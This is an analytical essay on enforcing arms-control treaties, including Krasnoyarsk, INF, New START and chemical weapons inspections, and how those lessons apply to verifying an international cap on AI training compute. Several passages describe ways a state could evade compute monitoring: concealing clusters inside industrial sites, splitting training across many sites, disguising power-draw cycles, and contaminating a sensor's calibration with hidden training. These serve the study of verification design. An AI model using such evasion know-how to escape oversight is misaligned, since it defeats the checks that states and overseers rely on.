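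Most of the governments that changed course expected some reward. North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Iran accepted the 2015 limits in return for sanctions relief, and Iraq became less willing to cooperate as it lost hope of such relief. But rewards were not enough to keep North Korea in compliance. According to the United States, it took the fuel and secretly began enriching uranium.

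Diplomats tend to stress agreement among the Security Council's permanent members when explaining why enforcement succeeds or fails. *Deterring Safeguards Violations* (Acton 2009) called enforcement the principal weakness of the nuclear regime and identified the problem as building consensus in the Council. UN sanctions require such agreement almost by definition, since any permanent member can veto them. But agreement explains the results of sanctions less well. The permanent members agreed on four rounds of sanctions against Iran between 2006 and 2010, and Iran kept installing centrifuges.

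The table has too few cases to show which of these explanations matters most. Five factors, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only nine rows, and one of those is a mechanism that nobody has used. Seven of the other eight concern three countries. In Iraq in 1991 and Syria in 2013, a vulnerable government faced a credible threat of force while the permanent members were cooperating, so nobody can tell which of the three produced the result. Causation may run the other way, since the permanent members may find it easier to agree when the accused state looks likely to give in. The table also leaves out governments that considered cheating and decided against it.

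*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) proposes a sixth explanation: how much each side cares. The Pentagon-funded study asks the same twelve questions about Germany after the First World War, the Soviet radar, Iraq and North Korea. It concludes that unequal stakes and resolve may matter more than anything else.

Germany is their clearest example. The Versailles Treaty of 1919 strictly limited its army, and Allied inspectors were supposed to check compliance. In 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, over unpaid reparations, after which Germany stopped almost all inspections for the year. Britain mainly wanted a stable Germany and tended to excuse violations, while France wanted strict enforcement but felt unable to act alone. By 1927 both were tired of trying to enforce the limits. Germany's military had never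 accepted them and kept preparing to rearm. Hitler began rearming openly in 1935.

Resolve is a plausible explanation, but it is hard to test. Historians usually judge a government's resolve by what it eventually did, which makes the explanation almost impossible to disprove. Koch and colleagues also find that the threat of military action was often the most effective inducement, though they acknowledge that in Germany it may have fed resentment of the treaty over the longer term.

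### Three models of compliance

Scholars disagree about why states break treaties and how the other parties should respond. In 1993, the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes set out the managerial model, which assumes that most governments intend to comply and fail mainly because the wording is unclear or because they lack the money, staff or time. On this view, the other parties should talk to the offender, clarify the rules and offer help.

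Supporters of the transformational model would start a treaty with modest obligations that nearly every state can accept, then tighten them as members get used to cooperating and come to see their interests differently. The political scientist George Downs and two colleagues examined this idea in 2000 and were sceptical.

Under the punitive model, a government weighs what it would gain by cheating against what it would lose. Negotiators who accept this model write penalties into the treaty and try to make them outweigh the gain.

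The record of the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties does not fit any one of these. Responses have depended heavily on the scale of the breach and on who committed it. Small breaches have led to consultation and cooperation, even where the treaty prescribes something tougher. South Korea's secret enrichment, for example, was not referred to the Security Council, though a literal reading of the IAEA's Statute would have required it. Large breaches such as Iraq's have generally triggered the prescribed procedure. But permanent members of the Security Council and their allies have been nearly immune to punishment.

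The Soviet biological weapons programme is probably the starkest case of that immunity. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built an enormous programme in breach of it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit each other's biological sites, but the visits lapsed within a few years, and nobody imposed a penalty.

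In some cases it is hard to tell whether the response to a breach reflected its scale or the identity of the state that committed it. OPCW members were lenient when Russia and the United States missed the 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons, which looks like the managerial response to a minor breach. But both countries still had thousands of tonnes of chemical agent, and members might have been less patient with a small state that had that much left.

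Whether a great power can shield its allies from enforcement also depends on procedure. The OPCW suspended Syria, and the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran went ahead, both over Russia's objections. But nobody has used a comparable procedure against a permanent member of the Security Council.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Under their arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed complaints in consultative commissions, where delegations from both sides met in private. Unlike the IAEA's Board of Governors, these commissions included no outsiders and could not settle a dispute by vote. The commission for the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 could consider any question of compliance, but each side gave it information only voluntarily. The treaty had no inspections, so the parties checked each other's compliance with satellites and other national technical means.

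The ABM Treaty restricted defences against nuclear missiles. American negotiators reasoned that if both countries remained vulnerable to retaliation, neither would have an incentive to strike first. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders and facing outward, because a large radar deep inside the country could also help to guide defensive missiles. Such radars take five to seven years to build and cannot be hidden from satellites, so the negotiators expected the restriction to give them years of warning before either country could deploy a national defence. A rule on registering AI chips would similarly give warning before a training run.

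In July 1983 American intelligence found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory. One of its two main buildings was to be 270 feet (82 metres) tall. American analysts thought construction had begun in 1981 or 1982, so they had missed it for a year or more despite its size.

The United States raised the issue of the radar in the consultative commission within a few months. The Soviet delegation replied that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and that nobody could judge its purpose before it was switched on. The explanation was weak, because the radar pointed toward the horizon and could not cover the sky directly overhead. A US government report in January 1984 called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, and the next one, in February 1985,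 called it a violation without qualification.

After Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, Soviet leaders stopped using the space-tracking argument in private and began to bargain. They offered to halt construction of the radar if the United States stopped modernising its radars in Greenland and Britain, which they said were also illegal. In 1988 Gorbachev offered to remove the equipment if both sides promised to stay in the treaty, and then proposed turning the site into an international space centre. The United States rejected these offers and insisted on demolition. In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and a month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly called the radar a "clear violation".

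Just over six years passed between the discovery and the concession, and the demolition took several more. By February 1993 the taller building was down from 19 storeys to five. In 1992 the United States had agreed in principle that Russia could turn the remains into a furniture factory, but it never saw any sign that Russia did.

Koch and colleagues give most of the credit on the American side to steady pressure at the highest levels, since the commission's talks achieved nothing visible. The United States threatened very little, and there is no evidence that senior officials considered economic sanctions. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan stopped observing the limits of an earlier, unratified treaty, but he was responding to Soviet violations in general. In March 1987 his administration called compliance an "essential prerequisite" for new agreements, but it signed one nine months later.

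Soviet motives had at least as much to do with the outcome. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and lower military spending, and the radar was an obstacle to both. Former Soviet officials said they had chosen Krasnoyarsk because building at a legal site in the far north, on permafrost, would have cost too much, and that they had expected the United States to treat the breach as a technicality. American defence officials suspected a more ambitious purpose, but the Soviets lost little by giving up the radar, which was unfinished and of little use by itself. A government that placed more value on what it had built, or less on good relations, might have held out indefinitely.

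### The collapse of the INF Treaty

Despite the radar, Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban was permanent, but inspectors could visit missile bases and the sites where each side destroyed its missiles for only 13 years, until 2001.

In 2013 the United States privately raised its suspicion that Russia had tested a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and in July 2014 it made the charge public. Russia denied it and accused the United States of breaking the treaty too, arguing in part that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 but settled neither charge. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and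 gave six months' notice that it would withdraw. Russia did the same with its own obligations in response, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty had banned.

*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., 2026) concludes that governments should take such complaints to the commission early and, where possible, in confidence, because positions tend to harden once accusations are public. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is mixed. The United States did raise the missile in private first. It complained publicly about Krasnoyarsk for more than five years, and the Soviet Union still backed down.

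The facts were also harder to establish this time. Satellites could show which way a radar faced, but not how far a parked missile could fly, and inspectors no longer had access. The United States relied on intelligence that it largely kept secret. Russia had already deployed the missile and presumably valued it more than the Soviet Union had valued a half-built radar. Its relations with the West had collapsed after it annexed Crimea in 2014, so it had little goodwill to protect. The United States had also become less attached to the treaty, because China was not a party and had built many missiles of the banned type.

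Withdrawal is therefore a limited form of enforcement. It stops the violator from benefiting from the other side's restraint, but it also legalises the violation. A threat to withdraw can restore compliance only if the violator would rather keep the treaty than the weapon. In June 2018, Koch and colleagues concluded that bilateral agreements are generally easier to enforce than multilateral ones, but they relied mainly on Krasnoyarsk, and the INF Treaty collapsed 14 months after they reached that conclusion.

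### New START without inspections

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces was New START, which took effect in February 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers (missiles and bombers). Its verification was unusually strong. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 arms-control agreements out of 100 for features such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections were automatic. New START got 57, second to its predecessor START I with 59, and the INF Treaty came third with 54. The Biological Weapons Convention got 19. The exact scores depend on weights the researchers chose, but it would be hard to blame the fate of New START or the INF Treaty on unusually weak inspection rules.

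Russia turned back an American inspection team in August 2022, according to The Washington Times (2023). On 21 February 2023 it announced it was suspending New START. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and arms talks included Britain and France. The treaty had a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension, and the US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called the move "legally invalid".

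The United States responded by withholding the same things. In March 2023 it stopped sending half-yearly data on its forces, which a spokesman said was meant "to encourage Russia to return to compliance" (Fortune, 2023). In June it revoked Russian inspectors' visas and stopped sharing the status and location of its missiles and launchers, as well as telemetry, the flight data that missiles transmit during tests. It continued to give notice of missile launches, probably because a misread launch could start a war. The State Department maintained that international law permits such measures to bring a state back into compliance (RFE/RL, *U.S. To Stop Giving Russia Certain START Nuclear Arms Data*).

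Russia never resumed inspections or data exchanges, so the countermeasures failed at their stated purpose. But the limits on weapons largely held. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the State Department found no "large-scale activity above the Treaty limits", though it thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

Fear of an American response may explain this restraint. Both countries had spare warheads, and the United States could have loaded some onto bombers within days or weeks, so neither could expect a lasting advantage from breaking the limits. A simpler explanation is that neither wanted more weapons yet, since both had planned their forces around the treaty. Either motive would produce the same behaviour, and the three years between Russia's suspension and the treaty's expiry are too short to tell them apart.

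New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered the previous September to keep to its main limits for another year, without verification. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The limits now depend entirely on reciprocity, and either side can exceed them without breaking any law. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the two countries' deployed arsenals could nearly double if both loaded every warhead they could, though it considers this highly unlikely.

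The United States cited China as a main reason for letting the treaty lapse. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with "only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate in 2026", according to RFE/RL. China replied that the United States and Russia should cut their far larger arsenals first. Reciprocal threats are harder to arrange among three powers than between two, because weapons one country builds to counter a second also alarm the third.

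At their Shenzhen summit in November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set no timetable, and the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that it contained no steps toward limiting arsenals. Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

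## Inspecting data centres on the model of UNSCOM and the chemical weapons treaty

Any useful AI treaty would have to let inspectors into American and Chinese data centres, but nobody can force either country to accept inspections as the Security Council forced Iraq to. Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are a closer model, because the great powers accepted them voluntarily. If inspectors carried out a challenge inspection of the suspected cluster of 20,000 chips, they would have a good chance of showing that it exists, but it would be much harder to show what it had computed before they arrived.

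### Finding the building

A government that requests an inspection needs an address and some evidence. Electricity use and cooling equipment are the most obvious clues. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 32 megawatts (MW) with cooling, as much as 26,000 American homes, and take up at least 5,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 MW, because their cooling plants look out of place on such small buildings. Their evidence is a single test, in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

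A government that wanted to hide the cluster could put it inside another large plant. Parshall assumes that the plant would have to use at least five times as much power as the chips to hide the extra load. Only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power, including refineries, steel mills and chemical works. An intelligence service could plausibly watch fifty sites, but about half generate their own power, so electricity company records would be little help in checking those. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

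The operator could also split the cluster into many separate groups of chips and still train one model, with each group holding a full copy and exchanging updates occasionally. In groups of 16, the 20,000 chips would need 1,250 sites. This would probably slow the training, since Parshall finds that splitting slows it most when the groups are numerous and short of memory. Each group would draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, which would stand out on its own meter because most businesses use far less power at night. Electricity companies have found similar loads before. In British Columbia, BC Hydro cut power theft by cannabis growers by over 80%, and Parshall estimates that each illegal site used about as much power as 16 chips. Groups hidden behind a larger customer's meter are harder to find. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the search would take about 30,000 visits a year, roughly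 as many as American workplace-safety inspectors make now.

A foreign government can take satellite pictures without permission, but it would rarely get meter readings from a rival's grid. Chip sales records might be more useful. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. The suspected cluster would be 2% of that million, so investigators might learn from sales records that chips are missing, but seldom where they went.

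An informant could reveal the location of a secret data centre, since large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and those lists leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. But a government could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched group, and such projects will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

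### The five days before entry

Suppose one government requests an inspection on day 60 of the training run because of a satellite image and a shipping record. Under the chemical weapons timetable, the inspectors might not get inside until day 65.

Removing the hardware in that time would be difficult. The chips would fill 2,500 servers of eight chips each, and even if the operator trucked them away, the power cables and cooling plant would remain. Copying the model would be much easier. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can send abroad in under half an hour. The operator could then wipe the training logs and use the chips for weather forecasting.

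The request would at least interrupt the training. The operator would lose five days of computation, about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and could resume at the same speed only if it had another cluster of the same size.

If the operator carried on training, inspectors might detect it from outside the site. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together at high power and then exchange results at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that detects this cycle in readings from a building's power meter. In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations.

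The best disguise they found was to vary sharply how much work the chips did in each cycle. This hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the software still caught at least 87% of such runs within a day. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267% more compute to reach the same quality. If that held for the suspected cluster, a model that normally takes 145 days to train would take between 280 and 530.

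The meter has to take at least two readings a second. Parshall notes that ordinary smart meters record every 15 minutes or every hour, so the electricity company's records could show that the building had run day and night for 60 days, but not that it had been training a model.

### Checks inside the building

The inspectors should probably start by counting chips. If they find 20,000 that the state never registered, they have established the first breach without looking at any software. They could then open a random sample of servers rather than all of them. If 1% of the 2,500 servers hold something other than what the operator says, opening about 280 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 5% do, about 58 are enough. A proposal for an international AI agency in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests restricting inspectors to randomly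 chosen chips or racks to protect trade secrets.

Inspectors can also use a chip count to estimate the most that the operator could have computed. In 65 days, the cluster would perform about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, and 1.1 × 10²⁶ at 100%, which chips don't reach in practice. The inspectors could therefore be fairly confident that this site had not yet broken a cap of 10²⁶, but if the cap were 10²⁵, they would know only that it could have. They would also need to know when the chips started running, and the count would miss any chips that the operator had already moved.

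The operator's logs might show what the chips had been doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that cloud companies already record chip-hours, network use and power for billing. But a secret cluster has no outside customers to bill, and its operator controls the logs. Deleting them is easier than forging them, because forged logs would have to match the power bills and the staff's accounts in interviews. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) argues that the IAEA's system works because analysts compare a state's declarations with what inspectors collect and what other sources report. A missing log would be suspicious but prove little, like the wiped computers UNSCOM found in Iraq.

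Chips that counted their own operations in tamper-proof hardware would largely solve this problem. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy enough of them, so inspectors could not rely on them before the early 2030s.

The network cables show whether the chips can work together as one machine. Fast links would not disprove the operator's claim to be forecasting the weather, because large weather models need them too. Developers can also train a model across separate groups of chips, so slow links would not rule out training. Inspectors could attach devices to monitor later traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a digital fingerprint and timestamp for all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have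 to show that its declared work matched those fingerprints. The gateway is still a schematic design, and it could not recover anything sent before inspectors installed it.

Re-running samples of work is the most direct way to test an operator's declarations. If the operator says its chips were forecasting the weather, inspectors can pick random stretches of that work, repeat them on computers they trust and compare the results. A match shows that the operator did the declared work, but does not rule out undeclared work. Inspectors therefore also have to add up the computing time of everything declared and check whether it accounts for the chips' full capacity. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) derives an upper limit on hidden computation from power readings, and Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, notes that this limit gets much tighter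 once inspectors can re-run the declared work. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might fabricate results it never computed, so inspectors need further tests.

These tests involve an AI company's most valuable secrets, so they would need a form of managed access. Baker and colleagues suggest a computing room where the operator controls the doors and outgoing cables while the inspectors control the machines. The company's model and data go in, and only a small amount of information comes out, perhaps just a pass or fail result.

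Inspectors could also leave sensors behind. Kimpson clamped a coil around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software trained only on recordings of the declared work (running a finished model, and idling) flagged anything that didn't match. It caught all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with the declared work, with a median delay of three seconds.

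The weak point is that inspectors have to record declared work on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson mixed about 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the software stopped detecting one kind of hidden training altogether and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely and then test the sensor by running training themselves. The experiment also used one chip and a very small model, so it was far smaller than a frontier training run on 20,000 chips.

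### What carries over

Several methods from Iraq and the chemical weapons treaty have direct equivalents in a data centre.

| Older method | Data-centre equivalent | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perimeter and vehicle checks | The same, plus control of outgoing data cables | The operator can copy the model before inspectors arrive |
| Tags and cameras on equipment | Seals on servers, cameras in the halls | They protect only sites that inspectors know about |
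| Declarations of stocks | Lists of every chip, server and network device | No body has the power to demand them |
| Tracking of imports | Tracking of chips from factory to data centre | Many chips are already in use |
| Managed access | Random racks, tests in a jointly controlled room | Nobody has tried it on a hostile state |

Import tracking may well work better for chips than it did for Iraq's growth media. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the essential manufacturing machines. A treaty body could cover chip production with far fewer checkpoints than the roughly 50 UNSCOM used to watch missile production.

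Tracking the chips after they are sold is harder. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests following up visits with live video inspections, which cost less, but warns that an owner could replace the feed with AI-generated footage of a compliant building. It would be safer for inspectors to install their own cameras, as UNSCOM did in Iraq.

### The same chips for lawful and banned work

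Inspecting data centres differs from inspecting chemical weapons sites mainly in what inspectors look for. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence*, observe that sarin has no civilian use, while the same computing cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. The contrast is a little overstated, since chemical inspectors also visit factories whose products have both peaceful and military uses. But they can test a wall for traces of nerve agent, whereas training above the cap leaves no equivalent trace because it differs from lawful training only in amount.

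This is why most proposals regulate the amount of computation rather than its purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls a direct ban on dangerous AI "currently intractable" because people understand the dangers too poorly. It recommends first exempting computers that could not support a large training run, then checking that the rest are not being used for one. This makes the inspectors' job manageable, but they could flag a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one.

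States are also less willing to let inspectors in when a data centre has both civilian and military uses. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking how it was used could learn how quickly the state can mobilise computing power and where the bottlenecks are. UNSCOM faced the same problem at Saddam Hussein's palaces.

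Inspectors also cannot undo a violation as they could in Iraq, because copies of the model may survive elsewhere. Daley writes that detecting a banned training run after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

UNSCOM's right to go anywhere also came from Iraq's military defeat, and nobody expects to defeat the United States or China. The strongest inspections that great powers have accepted were bilateral. Wan and colleagues attribute the high verification scores of START I, New START and the INF Treaty to political symmetry, since each side had an equal incentive to demand thorough checks and could offer the same in return. They found that treaties with many parties had weaker verification even when the weapons were equally dangerous.

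### Inspections without an accuser

The proposal by Andersson Sundén and colleagues would remove the need for any government to make an accusation. Their 2026 analysis uses the same Uppsala University database as Wan and colleagues and covers 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties. *Who Watches*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 31 agreements for the same 99 mechanisms, but the discrepancy makes little difference to the results.

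In bilateral treaties, the two parties inspect each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%). In treaties with more parties, an international body carries out the inspections under about 47% of mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues found that such bodies run 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections (69%), but only 21% of all mechanisms. This suggests states prefer a neutral institution when one of them is under suspicion. But the inference rests on only 13 mechanisms, and the database records what treaties allow, not what inspectors did. The count includes the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though nobody seems to have used its challenge inspections.

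The two teams draw different lessons from the same data. Chennery and colleagues would first have governments oversee AI companies under bilateral arrangements, and build an international inspectorate later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral arrangements will not be enough and want a new international body from the start.

The proposed body would run a global monitoring network that collects power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and whatever measurements companies volunteer. Its inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites and would visit others if a member asked or the data looked odd. A strong enough anomaly would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. For the suspected cluster, a steady new 32 MW load that matched no registered data centre could trigger an inspection without any government having to reveal its intelligence or risk embarrassment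 if inspectors found nothing.

They argue that states do not use challenge inspections when the violator has a great power behind it. The record of the chemical weapons treaty only partly supports this, since governments also seem to have feared that inspectors would find nothing or that no penalty would follow. An automatic trigger deals well with the fear of finding nothing, but it does nothing about the fear that a violation would go unpunished.

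### False alarms

If inspections start automatically, a false alarm can trigger one. In April 2026 Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection of training gives false alarms. Some figures now exist, but they come from one chip and from simulations.

Kimpson's sensor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, sensors on all 20,000 chips would raise about 55,000 false alarms a day, though one alarm is not enough to estimate a rate. A real training run would set off thousands of sensors at once, so the software could ignore isolated alarms. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate without assuming a violation.

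A single meter for the whole building looks more practical. Kimpson, Baker and Graham set the false-alarm rate at 0.1% for a full day of monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. At that rate, checking all of them daily would produce about 120 to 480 false alarms a year. That seems manageable, since the OPCW averaged roughly 320 inspections a year in its first two decades and the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. Operators could probably explain many of the alarms by phone, and Baker and colleagues recommend asking for clarification before doing anything more intrusive.

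The real number would probably be higher. The software detects a regular cycle of power use, so it would also be triggered by other work with a similar cycle and by lawful training, which many of these sites do all the time. A useful trigger would therefore have to be based on a mismatch with what the operator had declared, so every large site would have to declare its work in some detail. Extending the system down to groups of 16 chips could mean 30,000 visits a year in the United States alone, ten times as many as the IAEA makes worldwide.

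Some false alarms might even help. If inspectors regularly visited data centres and found nothing wrong, a visit would no longer imply an accusation, and inspections would be less likely to acquire the stigma now attached to the chemical weapons treaty's challenge inspections, which have never been used.

### Would states accept it?

States have been reluctant to let monitoring systems trigger inspections automatically. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, whose monitoring system Andersson Sundén and colleagues partly copy, has a network of 337 facilities to detect explosions and sample the air. But a member still has to request an inspection, and 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council have to approve it. The treaty has never entered into force, even though it leaves that decision to states and an underground nuclear explosion is much easier to define than a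 suspicious pattern of computing.

The recent trend is also discouraging. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala counts only two agreements from the 2010s with independent verification, and one of them, New START, has expired. Wan and colleagues expect states to accept reporting rules and agreed triggers for frontier AI more readily than deep access to systems and training data. Their view gives some support to the trigger, but less to the inspection that is supposed to follow it.

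A state could also accept the automatic trigger and then withhold the data it needs. Most of the monitoring network's information would come from governments and companies, including those being monitored. A government hiding a cluster could leave the cluster's electricity use out of the grid figures, or power it from private generators that the figures don't cover. Satellites and informants don't depend on the suspect's honesty, so the parties would probably have to keep the ordinary right to request an inspection alongside the automatic trigger.

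A milder version might be easier to negotiate. An anomaly could automatically require the state to explain itself within a few days, and an inspection would follow unless a large majority of members voted to stop it. The chemical weapons treaty decides inspections the same way, but only after a government requests one.

### Finding and keeping inspectors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors typically earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Few private employers compete for nuclear and chemical inspectors, but AI companies would want to hire the people an AI inspectorate needed.

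Money is probably not the main obstacle. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and paying that many people $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year. The parties could afford that, since the chips in the suspected cluster alone would cost about $600 million at $30,000 each. But international bodies would find it awkward to pay inspectors several times what their other staff earn.

Keeping the inspectors may be harder. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it loses expertise as a result. Permanent staff would need constant retraining, since AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months. Engineers on short loan from companies would bring current knowledge, but UNSCOM's visiting experts left too soon to learn the job. These engineers would also return to companies that compete with the ones they had inspected.

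### Better instruments and more distrust

Baker and colleagues make the best-developed case that verification can work. They propose six largely independent layers of checks: security features in the chips, network monitors, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They thought of a plausible defence against every form of cheating they identified. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that inspectors could verify many agreements without speculative new technology.

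Baker and colleagues list on-site inspections for hidden clusters among 15 supplementary methods, not among the six layers, because inspectors have to know where to go, and a state could put a data centre underground or underwater, or spread the training over many sites. They also say that until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around the chip features, network monitors and sensors. Ansari, who rated 20 proposed mechanisms from an engineer's perspective, found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. For now, a treaty would have to rely heavily on informants, interviews and spies.

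People with a background in arms control tend to worry more about politics. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, the nuclear specialists Panda and McKeon (2026) argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political rather than technical. They also warn against worst-case thinking, in which a government treats every conceivable way of cheating as a reason to reject an agreement.

Daley, a university's chief AI officer who draws on arms-control scholarship, cites the nuclear test-ban negotiations of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, rather than the science of detecting explosions. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

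Daley expects a worse problem with AI. A state that fears espionage would restrict what inspectors can see, leaving more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty at home would use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which would increase the fear of espionage. Better instruments might not help, because the software that detects a banned training run can also extract secrets from data that seemed harmless when the state handed it over.

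Baker and colleagues would answer that confidential testing can protect the secrets. Daley thinks it is still conjecture that this would work against a government's intelligence service. Which view is more convincing probably depends on the rule being checked. To check that a state has registered its large clusters, inspectors mainly need locations and chip counts. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, so rivals can accept that much exposure. To check a cap on training, inspectors also need to know how the owner used the chips, which makes Daley's worry much more convincing.

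Governments could start reducing the uncertainty before they agree on a treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. Daley wants agencies, AI companies and chip makers to run similar tests in much shorter cycles, measuring what each instrument detects and what sensitive information it reveals.

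## Deciding on violations of an AI limit and imposing penalties

If inspectors find 20,000 unregistered chips in a suspected building, somebody still has to decide whether the state has broken the treaty, and somebody has to penalize it. Most AI treaty proposals cover this in less detail than inspections, and one of the more detailed ones appears to let China and the United States veto findings against themselves. A snapback could get around that veto, but only if the other parties have something valuable to withdraw. Cutting off sales of AI chips would be an awkward choice of penalty, because the buyer would keep the chips it already has.

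### What the proposals would do about a breach

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which companies could train models above a certain amount of compute only while government AI safety institutes judged the risk acceptable. If an institute judged it unacceptable, the member states would have to make sure the developer paused, but the recommendations include no penalty for a state that let the developer continue. The institutes' judgements also might not be very independent, because an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. An American institute would then usually be judging American companies, which is closer to domestic nuclear regulation than to the IAEA.

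The same paper reviews a tougher idea from Robert Trager and others. An international organisation would certify states that met its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar trade rules, but they apply only to non-members, whereas under Trager's proposal a state could presumably lose its certificate for cheating. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising incentives. They cite research that found treaties more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms.

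*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, borrows principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would create an international body for monitoring, enforcement and research, and set a very low threshold of 10²¹ operations.

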